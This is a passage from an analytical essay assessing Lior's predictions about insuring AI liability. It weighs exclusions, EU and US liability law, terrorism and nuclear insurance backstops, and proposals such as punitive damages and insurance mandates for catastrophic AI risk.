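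Insurers publish little about their AI prices or claims, and what is known suggests modest protection. Under the warranty that Armilla sold before its Lloyd's policy, the premium was a percentage of the model's license fee, and the most a customer could recover was that fee. A hospital that paid $100,000 for a faulty model could get back at most $100,000, however much harm the model had done. The consulting firm Deloitte forecast in 2024 that AI premiums would reach $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, growing at about 80% a year. Counting back at that rate gives a market of about $43 million in 2024, so the forecast is better evidence that the market was small then than that it will become large.

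The biggest AI developers rely heavily on their own money to cover losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' funds to settle claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. Lior had predicted this in 2023, because large technology companies can absorb routine losses themselves and their largest possible losses exceed what insurers can offer. The prediction is awkward for her theory because it means insurers have the least influence over the companies that build the most capable models.

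### Are worries about insurability exaggerated?

Lior built on Kenneth Abraham's work on liability and insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." They argue that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI without naming it, and that policies that do name it will grow as cyber insurance did. In the draft they posted in November 2025, they also urged courts to consider each kind of harm separately, because difficulty insuring one need not affect the others.

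The last point is a good one, and ISO's narrower exclusion supports it. An insurer that uses it stops covering defamation by a chatbot but still covers a broken leg. The argument from silent coverage is weaker now, because insurers have begun to remove that coverage. The comparison with cyber insurance may prove right in the long run, but that does little to help a business that loses its cover this year, or a person it injures and cannot afford to compensate.

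An insurer that excludes AI from a cheap general policy may still consider it insurable and want to charge for it separately. If so, exclusions are the middle stage of Lior's sequence rather than a sign that insurers are leaving the market. The test is whether affordable cover appears for ordinary businesses, and by late 2026 it mostly had not.

### Liability law

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to harm them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Courts may also presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to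 prove.

The directive widens liability, which in Lior's theory should increase demand for insurance. It could also frighten insurers, as CERCLA did. But CERCLA applied to old pollution, whereas the directive applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline. Insurers can therefore change their prices before the new claims arrive, so a mass withdrawal like the one from pollution cover seems unlikely.

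In the United States, most changes to AI liability have come from courts and states. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so insurers have no verdict from the case to guide them. A California law that took effect that month bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which fits Lior's expectation that the government would be eager to help the industry. But state courts make most American tort law, and they can keep widening liability even if the federal government objects.

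### How the predictions have fared

Lior was wrong about the order in which exclusions and specialist policies would appear. She expected exclusions first, but Munich Re was selling AI cover about eight years before ISO's exclusions took effect. Early cover arose because a maker needed to win customers' trust, while Lior had expected it to arise from gaps in older policies.

| Lior's prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
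|---|---|---|
| Data on human work will help insurers price AI | Borne out for driverless cars, too early for most other uses | Swiss Re and Waymo's comparison of claims |
| AI accidents will resemble car or workplace accidents | Too early to judge | A short record says little about rare disasters |
| Insurers will offer cover where they see a profit | Borne out, on a small scale | Munich Re, Armilla, Relm and Vouch |
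| Lawmakers will avoid liability harsh enough to drive insurers away | Too early to judge | Wider liability in Europe, mixed signals in the United States |
| Separate platforms will limit correlated losses | Contradicted in its premise | Many products share a few developers' models |
| Makers will share the data that insurers need | Too early to judge | Insurers disagree about which data matter |
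| Insurers will replace silence with exclusions | Borne out in direction, still incomplete | ISO's 2026 forms, though most insurers remain silent |
| Specialist policies will then fill the gap | Too early to judge | Little cover for ordinary businesses |
| Large technology companies will mostly insure themselves | Largely borne out | OpenAI's limited cover and Anthropic's settlement |

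## Could insurance govern advanced AI, including catastrophic harm?

Lior wants governments to keep liability cover for AI available, without imposing a general duty to buy it. That may be enough for a delivery robot that knocks someone over, but it is much less clear that it would help with an accident that cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

### What Lior asks of governments

Lior's most modest proposal is official guidance for insurers. New York's insurance regulator published a framework for cyber insurance in February 2021, and she thinks a similar one for AI would be useful. She lists six of its priorities for insurers: eliminating silent coverage, estimating the losses if one event hit many customers at once, measuring each customer's risk rigorously, hiring security experts, educating customers and brokers, and requiring customers to report attacks to law enforcement.

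Such guidance would probably make insurers more competent, but it could also make cover scarcer. The easiest way to eliminate silent coverage is to exclude AI from every policy, and some insurers have already started adding exclusions. The reporting requirement looks more promising. If insurers made customers report serious AI accidents to a safety agency, the agency could pool data that no single insurer has, though Lior does not go that far.

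Lior also wants makers to carry the main burden of buying insurance, at least at first, because they can do the most to make a product safe. In cyber insurance, by contrast, users such as Merck and Mondelez bought the policies, while software producers such as Microsoft and IBM did not. Lior considers this economically undesirable, but short of compulsory insurance, she offers little that would prevent a repeat with AI.

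Lior's reluctance to compel anyone creates another difficulty. She writes that a government that makes insurance compulsory will have to ensure that everyone can get it, while a government that doesn't is less likely to push insurers to offer it. By her own reasoning, governments have less motive to carry out the policy she prefers than to make insurance compulsory.

Her remaining proposal deals with losses above a cap. In 1997 Congress capped the total that passengers could recover from a single American rail accident at $200 million. In 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. The judge who divided the money thought that reasonable awards would have totaled at least $264 million, so the victims received at least $64 million less than that, a shortfall of about a quarter. Congress raised the cap in 2015.

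More liability insurance would not have helped the Chatsworth victims, because the cap limited what the railway owed. Lior accepts that caps help insurers set prices, but she wants any legislature that imposes a cap to name who will pay the damages above it, most probably the government.

### Terrorism insurance as the model

Lior looks to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) as a model for public backing. Congress passed it in 2002, after insurers responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by excluding terrorism from their policies. Under the act, insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, but the customers need not buy it, as the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner explains in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Extension Act (TRIA)*. In return, the federal government shares the insurers' losses from large attacks. The act achieves the availability Lior wants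 without making customers buy cover, but it depends on requiring insurers to offer it.

The Treasury Secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism. (Lior's article names the Secretary of State by mistake.) Insured losses across the industry must also pass $200 million before the program pays. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, plus 20% of its losses above the deductible. The government pays the other 80%.

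An insurer with $500 million of premiums would have a deductible of $100 million. If an attack that meets the trigger costs the insurer $300 million, it pays the $100 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $200 million, which is $140 million in total. The government pays the other $160 million.

| Insurer's losses from the attack | Insurer pays | Government pays | Insurer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
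| $80 million | $80 million | Nothing | 100% |
| $300 million | $140 million | $160 million | 47% |
| $1 billion | $280 million | $720 million | 28% |

Once an insurer's losses exceed its deductible, it pays only 20 cents of each further dollar, so it has less reason to press customers to prevent the worst attacks than moderate ones. The government also charges nothing in advance for this protection, although it can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Public reinsurance for AI on the same terms would encourage insurers to offer cover but weaken their reason to police the companies they insure. A government could charge a premium based on the risk, but it would then have to price catastrophic AI accidents itself.

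TRIA also falls short of Lior's standard. She cites it as a law that makes somebody responsible for losses above a cap, but the program has its own cap. When insured losses in one year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. Lior gives the figure but doesn't mention that the victims of a large enough attack would be in the same position as the Chatsworth passengers.

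The act seems to have kept terrorism cover on sale. Many insurers dropped their terrorism exclusions for an extra premium. Senator Katie Britt's office says in *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Dave McCormick, Colleagues Introduce Legislation* that terrorism cover effectively became unavailable when the program briefly lapsed in 2014. Britt supports renewing the program, and a short lapse is weak evidence, but it fits the view that insurers were relying on the government. Nobody knows whether the program would pay claims smoothly, because no certified attack has ever triggered it.

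TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). On 28 September the Senate passed an extension to 2034 by unanimous consent. The two bills differed, so Congress still had to agree on one text, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Lior warned that a backstop needs political will. These votes show that political will can last for decades when an industry depends on the backstop, as builders do because they need terrorism cover to secure financing.

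A version for AI would also need someone to decide which losses it covers. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann asks whether a program designed for physical terrorism can work for a catastrophic cyberattack. AI would make this harder. If criminals used a model to help shut down a power grid, officials would have to decide whether the loss came from AI, terrorism or poor security at the power company, and insurers would not know in advance what the officials would decide.

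### Superhuman AI

Lior treats the singularity separately. She uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people across many fields, or that can improve its own abilities. She classes its dangers as "unknown unknowns", meaning that insurers cannot say what form the harm would take or how likely it is. She concedes that this leaves all three of her fight-or-flight predictors uncertain. She still expects insurers to offer cover, because she foresees immense demand and lenient lawmakers, and she thinks exclusions and caps can deal with the risk of widespread loss.

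But exclusions and caps protect the insurer. An insurer could sell a policy for the world's most dangerous AI system if the policy excluded catastrophes or paid at most $300 million. Lior's prediction would then come true, but the victims of a catastrophe would be hardly any better off. Her third predictor, that insurers avoid losses that trigger many policies at once, counts more heavily against insuring superhuman AI than against insuring anything else she discusses.

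In 2023 she thought this kind of AI should be decades away, if it came at all. Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in spring 2026 was closer to Lior, expecting AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that this happens this century. These milestones differ from each other and from Lior's, but a government that relied on having decades to design a compensation scheme would be taking a large risk.

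Superhuman AI is also the case in which Lior comes closest to supporting a mandate. She expects the market to fail because an AI system has no assets to compensate the people it harms. She would accept either compulsory insurance or a compulsory registry with a compensation fund. The law would have to name a person or company to pay for the insurance or the fund.

In 1996 Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", under which programmers would have to get an AI certified and pay a premium before selling it. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 extended compulsory motor insurance to self-driving cars, and made the insurer pay the victim directly if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would go further and have manufacturers finance a fund for all injuries from self-driving cars, once a quarter of registered vehicles are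 self-driving.

These schemes suit accidents that are frequent and individually small, such as car injuries, because a fund can estimate next year's claims from last year's. A fund for superhuman AI might collect contributions for twenty years, pay out almost nothing, and then face claims hundreds of times larger than its reserves.

### When the loss is larger than the company

Lior expects the largest technology companies to insure themselves, and reported cover for AI developers is small relative to their wealth. She gives the example of BP, which had no insurance to cover the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own funds. The cost eventually passed $60 billion. Self-insurance is not a problem as long as the company can pay for any accident it might cause.

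But even a very large company has the same weak incentives as a small one when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and each year runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million because it can't lose more than it has. A safety measure that removed the danger for $20 million a year would be well worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than the $5 million it could expect to save.

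A compulsory policy of $5 billion would barely change this. Even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, the safety measure would save the developer about $500,000 a year in premiums, apart from any margin the insurer added. To match the developer's incentives to the danger, the policy would have to cover the remaining $950 billion. Covid-19 had cost insurers $44 billion by early 2022, which was the third-largest catastrophe loss in their history. A mandate of realistic size would therefore have to rely on an insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover, since the premium alone would be too weak an incentive.

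In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the developer's calculations leave out $95 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident with $10 million of harm. If a court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would expect to pay another $95 million a year, which would make the safety measure well worth buying.

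Weil combines these punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance, where the required coverage increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay the punitive award would want to inspect the system before release, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not release it. The logic is sound, but courts would have to substantially change how they award punitive damages. American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards should rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss, whereas the award in the example is 950 times the loss. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, using evidence that insurers consider inadequate.

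One criticism of strict liability is that tort law is an expensive way to insure consumers, as Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, has argued in his work on product liability. The maker adds the cost of claims and lawyers to the price, so customers pay for coverage that many already have through health insurance. This is a good argument against making an AI company pay for every injury to its own customers. It is much weaker for bystanders, who gain nothing from a lower price, and most victims of a catastrophe would be bystanders.

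### Would insurers make developers safer?

The case for a mandate depends on insurers using premiums, conditions and inspections to make policyholders safer, which is known as regulation by insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged this idea in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), citing cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

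Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). The comparison poses a problem for Lior's argument, because cyber insurers mostly left security decisions to their customers and often could not learn from breach lawyers what had gone wrong. After an AI accident, a developer's lawyers would have at least as much reason to withhold their findings, which might expose the company's liability and its trade secrets.

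In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout accepts that insurers often fail as regulators and tries to explain when they succeed. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that could gain from an insurance mandate, though he reports that it did not fund the research. He compares a world with insurance to one in which liability, markets and self-interest operate without it. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

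In Trout's framework, the possible gain from insurance depends on how badly companies behave without it. He expects little improvement for small risks, or for accidents that harm a product's own users, because market forces already give companies some reason to prevent those. The potential gain is greater for catastrophes that harm outsiders. He argues that AI developers may take too little care because they are racing for market share, their rivals can benefit from safety research without paying for it, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. One developer's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, and the developer has no reason to take that harm fully into account.

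The policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market determine how much of that potential insurers realize. Trout concludes that the best arrangement is a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. He thinks this is unlikely to happen without a mandate, and he would forbid developers to satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to insure itself. He prefers this approach to a broad mandate that requires shallow cover for everything.

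This plan is more specific than Lior's, and it answers some of the criticism. A single insurer has no competitors, so it need not lower its standards to win business. It also keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. But it would have enormous power over which models reach the public, and no rival to correct it if it were too strict, too lenient or otherwise wrong.

### The nuclear precedent

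Nuclear power is the closest thing to a test of such a scheme. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a fraction of what a reactor accident might cost, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers provided $60 million of cover for a large reactor, the government promised another $500 million, and liability was capped at the total. Lior cites the nuclear industry as a case where government stepped in because insurers could not make a profit. Nuclear power is also one of the few technologies that insurance, or at least a public substitute for it, clearly helped get started.

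Congress later shifted most of the government's share to the industry. Each operator buys a first layer of cover from a pool of insurers. If the cost of an accident exceeds that layer, every operator must contribute up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. In 2024 the two layers totaled roughly $16 billion. This arrangement partly solves the pricing problem, because operators pay for a disaster after it happens and nobody has to guess the right premium beforehand. It also gives each operator a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

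They had other reasons too. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the mutual insurer that covers their own property required membership. American reactors have not had a comparable accident since. Insurance is at most part of the reason, however, because a federal regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down.

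The nuclear precedent is weakest on compensation. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion, or about twelve times the total coverage available under the American cap. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further relief for victims.

AI developers also differ from nuclear operators in ways that matter for a mutual. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their unreleased models. A mutual of five developers would also have few members to share a loss. If an accident cost $100 billion, each would owe $20 billion, and an accident caused by methods they all used might bankrupt several of them together. Reactors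 also change slowly, whereas a developer might replace an AI model before an insurer had finished examining it.

Trout himself considers the objection that an insurance mandate could crowd out direct regulation. Legislators might decide that an insured industry needs no safety agency, even though the nuclear insurance pool could not have replaced inspectors. Losing direct regulation would be most dangerous for the worst outcomes. An insurer has reason to prevent an accident like Three Mile Island, because courts would still be open afterward and it would have to pay. But if a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the financial system, no one could sue and no insurer would pay. An insurer that cares only about its own money therefore has no more reason than the developer to spend anything on preventing such a catastrophe, unless the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents.
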